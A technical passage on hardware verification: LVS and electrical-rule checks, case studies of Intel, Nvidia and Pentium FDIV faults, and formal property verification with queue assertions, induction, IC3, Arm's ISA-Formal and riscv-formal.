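| NMOS transistor | IN | GND (ground) | OUT | GND |

The schematic may list the same devices as the layout in a different order and under different names, so the tool has to match them up. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* describes each netlist as a graph with one node for every device and one for every net. Each edge connects a device to a net and is labeled with the device's terminal, such as "gate". The netlists match if there is an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing of their nodes that preserves all edges, labels and device properties.

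Tools sort the nodes into classes and refine the classes step by step, because trying every pairing would take far too long with millions of transistors. Devices are first classed by type and size, and nets by their number of terminals. In the inverter, all four nets have two terminals, so they start in the same class. The next step separates them by the kind of terminals they have. IN has two gates, OUT has the drain of each transistor, VDD has the source and bulk of the PMOS transistor, and GND has the source and bulk of the NMOS transistor. (Tools usually give source and drain the same label because they are interchangeable, but the four nets still differ.) Each net is now alone in its class and can pair only with the schematic net in the same class. Where a chip contains identical copies of a circuit, some classes keep several members, and the tool has to choose a pair and check whether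 the rest then matches.

Suppose a misplaced wire connects the gate of the NMOS transistor to OUT instead of IN. OUT then has three terminals and IN has one. No net in the schematic has one or three terminals, so the tool reports a mismatch. The same layout could pass DRC, since every width and gap in it might be legal.

LVS compares the structure of two circuits, whereas equivalence checking compares their function. The circuits P and Q of the previous section always give the same output, but a layout of Q would fail LVS against a schematic of P. This strictness suits the task, because the layout should contain exactly the transistors in the netlist.

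### Sizes, and what extraction ignores

Two circuits can have the same connections but different device sizes. A longer gate, for example, makes a transistor slower. Synopsys treats the comparison of such properties as an optional part of LVS. KLayout's *LVS Compare* requires exact equality by default, but KLayout applies this only to "primary" parameters. For a resistor, the resistance is primary and the length and width are not. Users can set a tolerance, which they often need because the drawing grid rules out the exact value. With one line each in the script, they can also ignore the gate length of every NMOS transistor or leave out a whole class of resistors. Someone who hasn't seen the script therefore can't tell which differences a clean LVS result rules out.

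The extracted values also depend on assumptions. In KLayout's *LVS Device Extractors*, the resistance of a strip is its number of squares (length divided by width) times a sheet resistance that the user enters. A strip 20 µm long and 2 µm wide has ten squares, so at 0.5 ohms per square its resistance is 5 ohms. If the factory's material is 10% more resistive, the real resistance is 5.5 ohms, but the LVS result doesn't change.

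Some devices are hard to recognise from their shapes. The OpenPOWER Foundation hosts a copy of an extraction file for SkyWater's process that lists devices the tool does not extract. Script-generated cells stand in for them, so the result depends on those cells being correct. The rules that Ansell published deliberately exempt antenna diodes from LVS and bar them from the schematic.

LVS also treats each net as a single point with one voltage, whether the wire is 1 µm or 1 mm long. But long wires delay signals, neighbouring wires disturb one another, and the supply voltage sags when many gates switch together. A separate extraction estimates the resistance and capacitance of the wires for timing analysis. Neither LVS extraction nor this one describes how a transistor changes after three years at high temperature.

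### Electrical-rule checks

KLayout's example script removes floating nets before it compares the netlists, so LVS can miss a stray piece of metal that connects to nothing. Electrical-rule checks look for such faults without a schematic. SkyWater's design rules include several of these checks, one of which flags wires with no path to a transistor or a pin. A designer can use a text label to exempt a wire that a higher level of the design will connect later, but the owners of the block and of the chip then have to agree on where the wire should go.

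Another rule requires each n-well to have a tap connected to metal, which keeps the well at a known voltage. But the program checks only for a contact on the tap, not whether the tap is connected to metal.

Voltages are harder to check, because shapes alone don't determine them. In Ansell's published method, the designer tags the regions that will carry a voltage outside the normal supply range. The tool follows the wires from each tagged region and flags any untagged source or drain they reach. If the designer forgets the first tag, the tool has nothing to follow. One layout rule has an exception for circuits that keep part of the silicon at a bias of at least 300 millivolts. The software cannot check the bias, so it accepts the label `hv_bb` instead, and SkyWater's technology staff have to approve the label's use. That approval depends on people understanding how the circuit will operate.

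### Cougar Point, 2011

A wrong voltage on one transistor caused one of Intel's most expensive hardware faults. In January 2011 the company stopped shipping Cougar Point, a chipset that connected its new processors to disks and other devices, because some of the disk ports could degrade over time.

*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Lal Shimpi, 2011), based on details from Intel vice president Steve Smith, traces the fault to one transistor in the circuit that distributed the clock to the four slower SATA ports. The transistor had a very thin gate oxide, and Intel had applied too high a voltage to it. The transistor leaked current, and the leakage could grow until the ports failed. Intel put the risk at 5% or more over three years of normal use. It had shipped about 8 million chipsets and set aside $700 million for repairs and replacements.

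The transistor was left over from an earlier design and wasn't needed, so Intel could fix the fault by changing a metal layer to cut off the transistor's supply. The fault first appeared in a later revision of the chipset, the only one that customers received. Engineers found it by running chips at raised voltage and temperature to imitate years of use.

The trade site SemiAccurate suspected a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault, partly because its writer could not think of a mechanism for a design fault. Intel's explanation is more likely, because Smith describes such a mechanism and, as SemiAccurate conceded, a fix in the metal layers is consistent with a design fault.

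Smith called the fault an oversight but named no layout rule or check that should have caught it, so the public record doesn't show whether Intel had one. If the schematic contained the same connection, LVS would have passed it. An ordinary spacing rule doesn't account for gate voltage. An electrical-rule check could have caught the error if it had used both the oxide thickness and the voltage on the net.

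### Intel's 13th and 14th generation processors, 2024

In 2024 Intel traced crashes in two generations of its desktop processors to damage from high voltage. *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* (Hannaford) locates the damage in a clock circuit inside the processor cores. The circuit aged unusually fast at high voltage and temperature, which changed the clock's duty cycle, the fraction of each cycle for which the signal is high. Circuits that use both the rise and the fall of the clock then have less time for part of their work. Affected processors needed a higher minimum voltage to run reliably.

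Hannaford, an Intel employee, lists four causes of the excess stress. Some motherboards exceeded Intel's power guidance. One algorithm in the microcode, the low-level program that helps control the processor, allowed high performance even when the chip was hot. Another microcode algorithm requested high voltages too often and for too long. Microcode and motherboard firmware together requested high voltages while the processor was almost idle. Intel corrected the firmware in several steps, and one update limited requests above 1.55 volts. According to Intel, that update was a preventive measure for processors without symptoms. It could slow further ageing but not repair a worn circuit.

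Layout checks could not have found the faulty voltage requests, because those were in the firmware, not the layout. The clock circuit itself might still have broken a rule. Design teams can simulate ageing at an assumed voltage and temperature. The circuit might have passed such a test on assumptions that the firmware later violated, or the test might have missed its weakness. Hannaford mentions neither a rule nor a test, and HotHardware's *Intel Details Root Cause Of 14th/13th Gen CPU Instability Issues* called the company "pretty vague" about the exact fault. The public evidence does not favour either explanation.

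### Nvidia's Blackwell, 2024

The problem with Blackwell, a processor that Nvidia designed for AI data centres, became known before mass production. In August 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported a change to one of the chip's masks to improve the yield. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to Fierce Sensors. In October he said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that this was "100% NVIDIA's fault", as quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*.

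All of these chips came from the same design, but only some worked. The difference must have come from variation in manufacturing or packaging that the design did not tolerate well enough. An LVS match does not rule this out, because a layout can match its schematic exactly and still be too sensitive to such variation.

Neither Kress nor Huang explained which shapes Nvidia changed. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* attributes the flaw to the processor die (the silicon itself) and reports that the manufacturer, TSMC, discovered it late in production. TechPowerUp (2024) mentioned earlier rumours about TSMC's method of packaging the chips. Nothing public shows whether a design rule covered the fault. There may have been no rule against it, someone may have waived a violation, or the problem may have been outside the scope of DRC. Huang accepted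 the blame, but that doesn't indicate which of these happened, since a designer can be responsible for a weak layout that breaks no written rule.

### When the chip differs from the file

DRC and LVS examine the file sent to the factory, not the manufactured chip. Becker (2013) presented an extreme example of how the two can differ. He and his colleagues created a hardware trojan, or malicious modification, by changing only the doping of existing transistors. The altered circuit behaved differently but looked normal on all the metal and polysilicon layers, even under detailed optical inspection. One of their demonstrations weakened a random number generator. At the time, nobody had reported a hardware trojan in a real product, but dishonest factories were a recognised concern.

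An LVS script that reads the doping layers might detect the altered doping if it were in the design team's own file. But if someone at the factory makes the change later, the file still matches its schematic, so the earlier LVS result remains correct for the file but doesn't apply to the chip.

In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues showed that the trojan was easier to detect than it first seemed. An electron microscope can distinguish the types of doping once an analyst has stripped the chip down to its contacts. The method destroys the chip, so a buyer can test a sample from a batch but not the chips that go into service.

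## Formal property verification and the properties nobody wrote

Equivalence checking and LVS compare each description of a chip with an earlier one, so an error in the original RTL passes both. To find errors in the RTL, engineers use formal property verification. They write properties, which are conditions that must hold in every state the design can reach, and a model checker tries to prove them. This checks the design only against the listed properties, and the list is rarely complete, so a faulty design can satisfy all of them.

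### A queue and two assertions

Suppose a queue with room for four entries holds data passing from one block of a chip to another. In each clock cycle, the sender can set the input `push` to 1 to add an entry, and the receiver can set the input `pop` to 1 to remove the oldest one. Besides the data, the queue stores a 3-bit `count` of its entries and a one-bit flag, `full`. It ignores a push while `full` is 1 and a pop while `count` is 0. In every cycle, it updates `count` and sets `full` to 1 if the new count is 4 and to 0 otherwise. A reset sets both `count` and `full` to 0.

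A model checker treats such a circuit as a transition system. *Agentic-IC3* (2026) defines a transition system by its state variables X, a condition Init(X) that holds in the starting states, and a relation T(X, X′) that holds if the circuit can move from state X to state X′ in one cycle. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from a starting state. The queue's count and flag have 8 × 2 = 16 combinations, but only five are reachable: counts 0 to 3 with the flag at 0, and count 4 with the flag at 1.

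Here are two properties of the queue in plain words.

1. The count never exceeds 4.
2. If a push arrives while the queue is full, and no pop arrives, the count stays the same.

In SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, they become two assertions:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) count <= 4);
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  full && push && !pop |=> count == $past(count));
```

The tool tests each condition at every rising edge of the clock. When the trigger to the left of the arrow `|=>` holds, the condition on the right must hold one cycle later. `$past(count)` is the count one cycle earlier.

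Both assertions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite run of the circuit can show a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a full queue having room again. No finite run can show a violation of it, because room might appear in the next cycle. It takes an endless run, such as a loop in which the queue stays full forever. Even a correct queue stays full if the receiver never pops, so the proof needs a fairness assumption that the receiver eventually will.

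### Searching forward from reset

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of cycles, k. The tool makes a copy of the circuit's logic for each cycle and passes a SAT solver the formula

Init(s0) AND T(s0, s1) AND … AND T(sk−1, sk) AND (NOT P(s0) OR … OR NOT P(sk)),

where P is the property and s0 to sk are the successive states. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they form a counterexample, a run from reset to the violation that an engineer can replay in a simulator. If no such values exist, the tool raises k and tries again.

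Suppose the designer computes the flag from the old count instead of the new one, so that `full` changes one cycle late. The solver finds no violation of the first assertion with k = 4, but with k = 5 it finds one that takes five pushes. After four pushes the count is 4 but the flag is still 0, so the queue accepts the fifth push and the count becomes 5.

*From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a property check can end in three ways. The tool proves the property for all time, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time after showing that the property holds for some number of cycles. The last outcome is called a bounded result.

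A 40-cycle bounded result is much stronger than a 40-cycle simulation because it covers every input sequence of that length. The queue has two one-bit inputs, so there are 4^40, or about 1.2 × 10^24, such sequences. But the result doesn't cover cycle 41. If the queue had 64 entries and the same late flag, the first violation would need 65 pushes, and the 40-cycle result would be clean. A bounded result is a proof only if every reachable state can be reached within the bound. Four cycles are enough for the four-entry queue, but engineers seldom know this number for a large design.

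### Induction

Induction, which sequential equivalence checking also uses, can cover all cycles at once. The tool proves that P holds at reset and that every clock cycle preserves it. The second proof starts from any state that satisfies P, reachable or not, so it often fails for properties that are true. In the correct queue, a count of 4 with the flag at 0 satisfies the first assertion, but a push then raises the count to 5. The queue can never reach that starting state, so the failure does not reveal a bug. Engineers call such a case a counterexample to induction.

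In k-induction, the tool assumes that P holds in K consecutive states and proves it for the next one. It also has to check P in the first K cycles after reset. K = 2 is enough for the queue. The queue recomputes its flag every cycle, so the second of two consecutive states can't have a count of 4 with the flag at 0.

A larger K doesn't always help. Suppose that, to save power, the queue updates its flag only in cycles with a push or a pop. It could then idle with a count of 4 and the flag at 0 for any number of cycles before a push raises the count to 5. Ding and colleagues call this a spurious loop, because the looping states satisfy the property but are unreachable. The tool can rule the loop out by requiring the K states to all be different, which takes more computation as K grows. The alternative is to add a helper assertion that excludes the unreachable states, in this case that `full`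 is 1 exactly when `count` is 4. The tool proves the helper by induction, then uses it to prove the original assertion the same way. In large designs, finding the right helpers can take experienced engineers months, and some teams now use language models for it.

### IC3

IC3, also known as property directed reachability, builds helper properties automatically. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) compares IC3's strategy to how an industrious person proves a theorem through a series of lemmas. Each query to the SAT solver covers a single clock cycle, so the tool does not need a copy of the circuit for each cycle.

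The algorithm keeps a series of frames, each of which is a set of states. Frame F0 contains the starting states. Each later frame Fi contains every state that the circuit can reach within i cycles, and usually some that it can't. As *CIll* (2026) describes, the algorithm alternates between blocking bad states and propagating what it has learned. It could work as follows on the power-saving queue, with the first assertion as P.

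1. F1 starts as the set of all states that satisfy P. The solver looks for a state in F1 from which one step violates P, and finds the one with a count of 4 and the flag at 0.
2. The solver checks whether F0 can lead to that state. F0 contains only the reset state, from which the count can only stay at 0 or rise to 1, so the answer is no.
3. The algorithm adds a lemma to F1 that excludes the state. It first tries to drop conditions, so that the lemma excludes as many states as possible. Here it can ignore the two lower bits of the count. The lemma becomes "the count is below 4 or the flag is 1".
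4. The algorithm tests whether the lemma still holds one cycle after any state in F1. It does, so the lemma also applies to F2. F1 and F2 are now equal, and the proof is complete.

If F0 could have led to the bad state in step 2, the algorithm would have found a counterexample. In later frames, a state that leads to a bad state becomes a new target, and the algorithm searches backwards from it. A chain of such states that goes back to reset is a counterexample.

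The final frame is an inductive invariant, like the condition that proved the retimed circuit equivalent to the original. For the queue, it contains nine states, although only five are reachable, so an invariant doesn't have to describe the design exactly. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) notes that IC3 returns the invariant as a certificate.

### Faulty queues that pass

A correct proof can still mislead the people who read its result. Suppose the engineer who checks the queue with the late flag believes that the sender never pushes into a queue with four entries, and writes this down as an assumption:

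```
assume property (@(posedge clk) count == 4 |-> !push);
```

(The arrow `|->` refers to the same cycle.) The tool now ignores every run with such a push, including the run of five pushes, and proves the first assertion. But the real sender receives only `full`, not `count`, so it can't ensure the assumption holds, and the chip will overflow its queue. Engineers can't avoid assumptions altogether, since a correct block may depend on its neighbours following a protocol.

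The same assumption also disables the second assertion. Suppose a queue's flag is correct, but a push into the full queue clears the count and loses all four entries. The second assertion was written to catch such faults, but it is triggered only by a push into a full queue, which the assumption rules out. The assertion therefore holds whatever the queue does, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

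Other faults pass even without the assumption. A queue that returns the newest entry instead of the oldest satisfies both assertions because neither refers to the data. So does a queue that ignores every pop, since its count rises to 4 and stays there.

| Queue | First assertion | Second assertion | Both, under the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes | Pass |
| Flag changes one cycle late | Fails | Passes | Pass |
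| Push into the full queue clears the count | Passes | Fails | Pass |
| Newest entry comes out first | Passes | Passes | Pass |
| Queue ignores every pop | Passes | Passes | Pass |

### Checking the properties

Engineers can check a doubtful assumption by turning it into an assertion about the neighbouring block and trying to prove it there. For the queue, this proof would fail and expose the mistake. But the proof requires that block's RTL, which the team may not have if the inputs come from another company's chip.

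A cover property makes the tool look for a run in which a given event happens, instead of a run that violates a property. Covering the trigger `full && push && !pop` would reveal the vacuous pass, because the tool would report that no run reaches it. But finding one such run doesn't show that the assumptions are harmless. In the queue with the late flag, the same cover property succeeds even under the bad assumption. After a pop from a count of 4, the flag is still 1 while the count is 3, and a push is allowed. The tool finds that run, but the overflow stays hidden.

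The cone of influence of an assertion is all the logic that can affect whether it holds. The queue's data storage is outside the cones of both assertions, so no fault there could make either fail. Logic outside every cone is easy to report, but logic inside a cone may be unchecked too. The pop logic affects the count, so it is in both cones, yet the queue that ignores pops still passes.

Mutation testing helps find missing properties. The tool makes a small deliberate change to the RTL, such as removing the subtraction from a buffer's entry count on a pop, and repeats the proofs. If they all still pass, a property is probably missing. Some changes have no effect on behaviour, though, so an engineer has to examine those that pass every proof. Each change also needs its own set of proofs. Mutation testing can't reveal that the designer forgot to build a feature, because there is no code to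 change.

The strictest test is a completeness check, which determines whether two circuits could both satisfy every property and still give different outputs for the same inputs. The correct queue and the newest-first queue are such a pair, so the two assertions are incomplete. A set that passes this check is effectively a second description of the design, and writing one takes a lot of work. It can also describe the wrong design, because the check would still pass if the engineer misunderstood the block's purpose and wrote a complete set of properties for a newest-first queue.

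### Arm's ISA-Formal

Processor designers already have a long second description of how the processor should behave, the instruction set architecture (ISA). *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how Arm turned its ISA into properties. Arm's manual for its larger processors has over 2,500 pages and 1,280 instruction encodings, so instead of writing the properties by hand, the team wrote a program that translates the manual's machine-readable source into Verilog.

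Each class of instructions gets its own check. The model checker starts with an empty pipeline, feeds in arbitrary instructions for a limited number of cycles, and then examines an instruction of that class. Engineers write extra code for each processor to extract the register values just before and after that instruction. For an addition, the property is that the destination register ends up with the sum of the two source registers. Because the earlier instructions are arbitrary, this simple property also detects errors in how instructions affect one another.

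One such error was in a processor that runs two instructions at a time. To save time, processors forward a result directly to the next instruction that needs it. This one could forward a result from a conditional instruction whose condition was false, although such an instruction should have no effect. Triggering the error took at least five instructions in a particular alignment. The model checker found it in two minutes, using about a dozen handwritten properties. Another error was in the logic that fuses two adjacent instructions into one operation. Arm had tests to confirm that fusion happened when it should, but it is hard to test that fusion never happens otherwise.

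Arm tried the method on three processors that were already in the last phase of development, then used it on five more at various stages. It found errors in all eight. Reid and colleagues don't say how many errors it found, but they report that 25% affected floating-point and vector instructions, 21% memory instructions, 21% branches, 18% integer instructions, and the rest exceptions and system instructions. Without the total, or a count of errors that escaped detection, these figures can't show how much the method reduced the risk. The individual errors are better evidence, since other tests had missed some of them.

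The floating-point and memory errors were in the surrounding control logic, because ISA-Formal does not check the arithmetic unit or the memory system themselves. For some units, the checker accepts the processor's own output as the expected result. Arm recorded these gaps and used other methods to check them. The checks also left out instruction fetching, memory management and the mechanism for taking exceptions. All the results were bounded, so a longer sequence of instructions could still go wrong.

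The team needed to limit its checks of floating-point results to a few simple inputs, such as 0, 1 and infinity, for which the expected results are easy to specify. An assumption would have restricted every check on those instructions, including whether they write to the right register, so the engineers added a signal that turns off only the comparison of results for other inputs. They used assumptions to hide known bugs so that the tool would look for new ones, and removed each assumption once the designers had fixed the bug. If someone forgot to remove one, it could keep hiding bugs, as an assumption hid the queue's overflow.

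### Errors in the specification

The ISA specification can itself be wrong. *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (Reid, 2019) collects several years of work on finding such errors at Arm. Arm's manuals described instructions in pseudocode that nobody had ever run. Making it executable meant changing about 12% of its lines, though most of the mistakes were syntax and type errors that would not have confused a human reader.

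Reid then ran Arm's conformance tests on the specification itself. The tests for the 64-bit architecture alone include over 11,000 programs, which execute 2.5 billion instructions. One failure revealed a mismatch between the specification's pseudocode and its English text. The test had originally agreed with the pseudocode, but Arm's reference simulator followed the English, and someone who noticed the conflict had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects confirmed that the pseudocode was right, so Arm had to correct the text, the test and the simulator.

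Comparing the specification with real processors was less productive. According to a 2016 paper in the thesis, the ISA-Formal checks found no errors in the published part of the specification. In a blog post from the same year, *Verifying against the official ARM specification*, Reid (2016) wrote that the team had found bugs in the specification too. Both statements can be true if those bugs were in the unpublished parts. A low yield is understandable because the designers built the processors from the same specification and could have copied its mistakes.

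In a 2017 study, also part of the thesis, Reid used a reference that was less likely to share the specification's mistakes. He wrote 59 short properties of Arm's v8-M architecture for microcontrollers, based on the English rules in the manual, recent bugs and conversations with the architects. One property concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops because it cannot report a fault. The processor may leave lockup only through one of two kinds of reset, a debugger, or an exception of higher priority. A solver then checked whether the 15,000-line formal specification satisfied the properties.

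This exposed 12 bugs in the formal specification, two of them security bugs, although Arm had already tested it extensively. In the most serious one, a processor without the security extensions could treat a memory access as secure, which should never happen. Reid also reports nine problems in the English text. One rule had been true of the previous version of the architecture, and nobody had updated it. Arm fixed all 12 bugs. The test suites and the overlap between the formal and English parts had kept the bugs from affecting any processors, but they could have misled anyone who relied on the formal part for a proof.

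The properties and other conditions, such as limits on array indexes, produced 315 proof tasks for two versions of the architecture. The solver completed 299 of them. Three failed, probably because they lacked helper invariants, and 13 timed out. Seven of those 13 were invariants that the other proofs assumed, so, as Reid notes, the proofs as a whole were not yet sound. The bugs were still real, because the architects could confirm each one.

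Reid cites a 2012 case in which a gap between specifications caused harm. Intel's and AMD's manuals differ in how they describe SYSRET, the instruction that returns from the operating system to a program. As a result, the Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, had a vulnerability on Intel processors that let an attacker gain higher privileges. Checking each processor against its own manufacturer's manual wouldn't have revealed the difference, because neither manual covered both companies' processors.

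### The state of the tools

Arm's checks depend on internal code, but designers of processors for RISC-V, an open ISA, can use a free counterpart called riscv-formal. The processor must report each completed instruction, including the registers and memory it used, through a standard set of signals. YosysHQ's *Verification procedure* lists a check for every instruction, along with checks on the whole processor, such as that it never completes the same instruction twice and never freezes. The check for freezing is a bounded liveness property, which requires the next instruction to finish within a set number of cycles.

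The user chooses the number of cycles for each check, using cover properties to see how many are needed to reach interesting states. If the configuration file gives no number for a check, riscv-formal does not generate that check, so a run may pass with some checks missing. A separate completeness check confirms that the processor can't complete an instruction that has no check. The project also compares its instruction models with those of Spike, a RISC-V simulator, to guard against errors in the reference.

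The bugs in YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* suggest why ordinary tests miss so many. One jump instruction has to clear the lowest bit of the address it computes. Several processors did not, but compilers generate code in which that bit is already 0, so running compiled programs rarely reveals the error. In another processor, a division that began before a reset could deliver its result to the first division after the reset. Some teams fixed a bug in the handling of reserved instructions and later put it back because someone had misread the standard. A proof applies only to the version of the RTL that the tool checked, and YosysHQ recommends repeating the checks even after trivial changes.

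The Hardware Model Checking Competition measures how well proof tools perform. Eleven teams took part in 2025 (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*). The winner of the main safety track, rIC3, solved 274 of 330 problems within an hour each on 16 processor cores, with 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples. Across the safety and liveness tracks for circuits described bit by bit, there were 86 problems out of 594 that no tool solved. For circuits described with whole numbers, there were 171 out of 640. The organizers had first removed problems that every tool could solve in ten seconds, so these figures understate how often the tools succeed.

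Wrong answers were rare. The organizers' checking programs rejected 23 of 833 counterexamples and 9 of 992 proof certificates in the bit-level tracks. A rejected certificate means that the tool failed to justify its answer, though the property may still be true. Since 2024, a proof in the safety track has needed a certificate to count (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*). Checking took 33 hours in total for the bit-level tracks, compared with 900 hours for solving.

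Large industrial designs are harder to verify. Ding and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, collected 587 properties from 13 design families, five of which came from commercial graphics chips and processors. rIC3 proved only 10.8% of the properties, although the software that prepares designs for it could not read one of the commercial families. A leading commercial tool left the commercial properties, which human experts had written for the designs' final approval, unresolved after 12 hours. Without helper assertions, a team in that position must decide from bounded results alone whether to send the chip to the factory.

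## The Pentium division error of 1994

In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it divided some pairs of numbers wrongly. A lookup table in the divider contained 0 in a few places where it should have contained 2. The faulty part is small and well documented, so it is possible to work out which of the checks described so far would have found the error. The answer depends on how the wrong entries got into the table, which is still disputed.

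Intel's testers noticed the problem in mid-1994, and the company corrected the design without announcing it. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was studying twin primes (pairs of primes such as 11 and 13) when three Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. His emails reached online forums, where Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at the company Vitesse, deduced the divider's algorithm from a list of wrong results. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, also gave a simple example in which his Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplied the result by 3,145,727, and returned 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835.

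Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. The recall cost $475 million, as Shirriff recounts in *Intel's $475 million error*, an analysis based on photographs of the chip.

### Quotient digits from −2 to 2

The Pentium used SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it in the late 1950s. Like long division on paper, it finds the quotient one digit at a time. The Pentium's version works in base 4, so each step yields two bits, while Intel's previous processor, the 486, found one bit per step. The digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0 to 3, so the divider never has to multiply by 3, which would take an extra addition. Multiplying by 2 takes only a shift. The negative digits also let the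 divider choose a digit that is slightly too large and subtract the surplus later.

Let d be the divisor and p the current remainder, which starts out as the dividend. The hardware first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2. In each step it chooses a digit q and computes

next p = 4(p − qd).

If the digits are q0, q1, q2 and so on, the quotient is q0 + q1/4 + q2/16 + …

Dividing p = 1.25 by d = 1.5 gives a quotient of 5/6. The first digit is 1, which leaves a remainder of 4(1.25 − 1.5) = −1. The second digit can be −1 or 0. If it is −1, the remainder becomes 4(−1 + 1.5) = 2, every later digit can be 1, and the quotient is 1 − 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 5/6. If it is 0, the remainder becomes −4, every later digit has to be −2, and the quotient is 1 − 2/16 − 2/64 − … = 5/6 again.

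This freedom has a limit. The digits still to come can contribute at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the divider can finish correctly only if

|p| ≤ (8/3)d.

The next remainder satisfies this bound exactly when |p − qd| ≤ (2/3)d. The digit 2 is valid when p/d is between 4/3 and 8/3, the digit 1 between 1/3 and 5/3, and the digit 0 between −2/3 and 2/3, with mirror-image ranges for −1 and −2. Because the ranges overlap, a rough estimate of p/d is enough to choose a digit. The divider can't recover once it has used a digit outside its valid range, and *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) warns against a popular belief that the overlap lets SRT division correct any mistake.

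### The table and its index

The Pentium looked up each digit in a table with 2,048 entries. The 11-bit index combines four bits of d after the binary point (the bit before it is always 1) with seven bits of p, three of them after the point. Each entry covers a cell that is 1/16 wide in d and 1/8 high in p. Many cells lie beyond the bound, which a correct division never crosses, and Intel set these to 0.

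The Pentium stored the table in a programmable logic array (PLA), a grid of transistors in which each row recognises a pattern of input bits. A row can cover many cells, so 112 rows were enough for the whole table, and no transistor corresponded to a single entry.

The Pentium's divider stored p as two numbers, a sum word and a carry word, that add up to p. This avoided the delay of an ordinary adder, where a carry may have to travel through every bit, but it complicated the lookup. Before each lookup, the divider rounded both words down to multiples of 1/8 and added only those shorter numbers to get the index. Suppose p is 3.94. If the words are 2.05 and 1.89, they become 2 and 1.875, and the index is 3.875, the correct cell. If the words are 2.10 and 1.84, they become 2 and 1.75, and the index is 3.75, which is one cell too low. Because the rounding can lower the index by 1/8, the table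 has to hold a valid digit in both cells.

For a divisor just below 1.5, p can be almost 4, so the entries at 3.75 and 3.875 both have to be 2. The faulty Pentium had 2 at 3.75 but 0 at 3.875.

### One wrong step

Coe's example reaches that entry. After scaling, the dividend is 4,195,835 / 2^22 ≈ 1.000365 and the divisor is 3,145,727 / 2^21 ≈ 1.4999995. The first eight digits are correct and leave p ≈ 3.9427, just inside the limit of (8/3)d ≈ 4.0000. With the correct digit, 2, the next remainder would be

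4(3.9427 − 2 × 1.4999995) ≈ 3.7709,

which is also within the limit. But the table returns 0, so the divider computes

4(3.9427 − 0) ≈ 15.7709.

This is almost four times the limit, and no later digit can bring it back. Even with the largest digit in every step, the next two remainders would be about 51 and 192. In general, if p exceeds the limit by e, the digit 2 gives

4((8/3)d + e − 2d) = (8/3)d + 4e,

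so the excess quadruples with every step.

The circuit could not store such numbers, because its remainder ran only from −8 to just under 8. The value 15.7709 wrapped around to 15.7709 − 16 = −0.2291. That is a legal remainder, so the rest of the division proceeded normally, but from a number that was 16 too small. The quotient was 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045. Multiplying the difference by the divisor gives the missing 256.

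Pratt's 1995 paper *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* works through the same calculation for a divisor near 18/16. A remainder of 3 becomes 12, which the circuit reads as −4. That is also outside the table's valid range, so the table returns 0 again. The remainder then becomes −16, which wraps around to 0, so the whole remainder is lost after two steps.

Edelman proves that the first eight digits are always correct. For dividends and divisors between 1 and 2, this limits the error in the quotient to about 0.00005, and Coe's example is one of the worst cases. The error is equally likely to start at almost any later step, so most wrong quotients are much closer to the correct value.

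### Why failures were rare

The table has 16 columns, one for each value of the four divisor bits. Shirriff traced the transistors and found that every column was missing the topmost entry that should have been 2. Only five of these 16 missing entries can affect a result.

In Shirriff's simulation of a generic SRT divider, remainders reach these cells often enough that about one division in a thousand would fail. The Pentium avoided this failure rate by luck. Where two digits were valid, its table happened to hold the higher one, which subtracts more and keeps p away from the top of the table. Without the carry-save truncation, no division would have reached a missing entry. The truncation sometimes makes the table return the lower of two valid digits, so remainders can occasionally reach five of the cells.

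Edelman traces this path backwards. A remainder can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and can reach that lower cell from elsewhere only if the truncated bits have their largest possible effect. This requires long runs of 1s in the sum word, the carry word and the divisor. As Coe and Tang had already proved, the divisor must start with 1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010 or 1.1101 and continue with six 1s. About one divisor in 205 fits this pattern (5/16 × 1/64), but an error also requires a dividend that takes the remainder through the right cells.

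Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (December 1994) reports Intel's figure that division fails for about one in 9 billion operand pairs (1.14 × 10^−10). Intel ran more than a trillion test divisions, and the results agreed with this figure.

### The chance of finding a rare error by testing

If a random division fails with probability r, then n independent divisions all succeed with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one failure is

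1 − (1 − r)^n.

If a random division triggers the error with probability r, the chance of hitting it at least once in n divisions is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For a 95% chance, (1 − r)^n has to be 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), which is very close to 3/r. With r at one in 9 billion, n is about 27 billion. The 80 million test vectors that AMD ran on its K7 processor would have had a less than 1% chance of hitting an error this rare.

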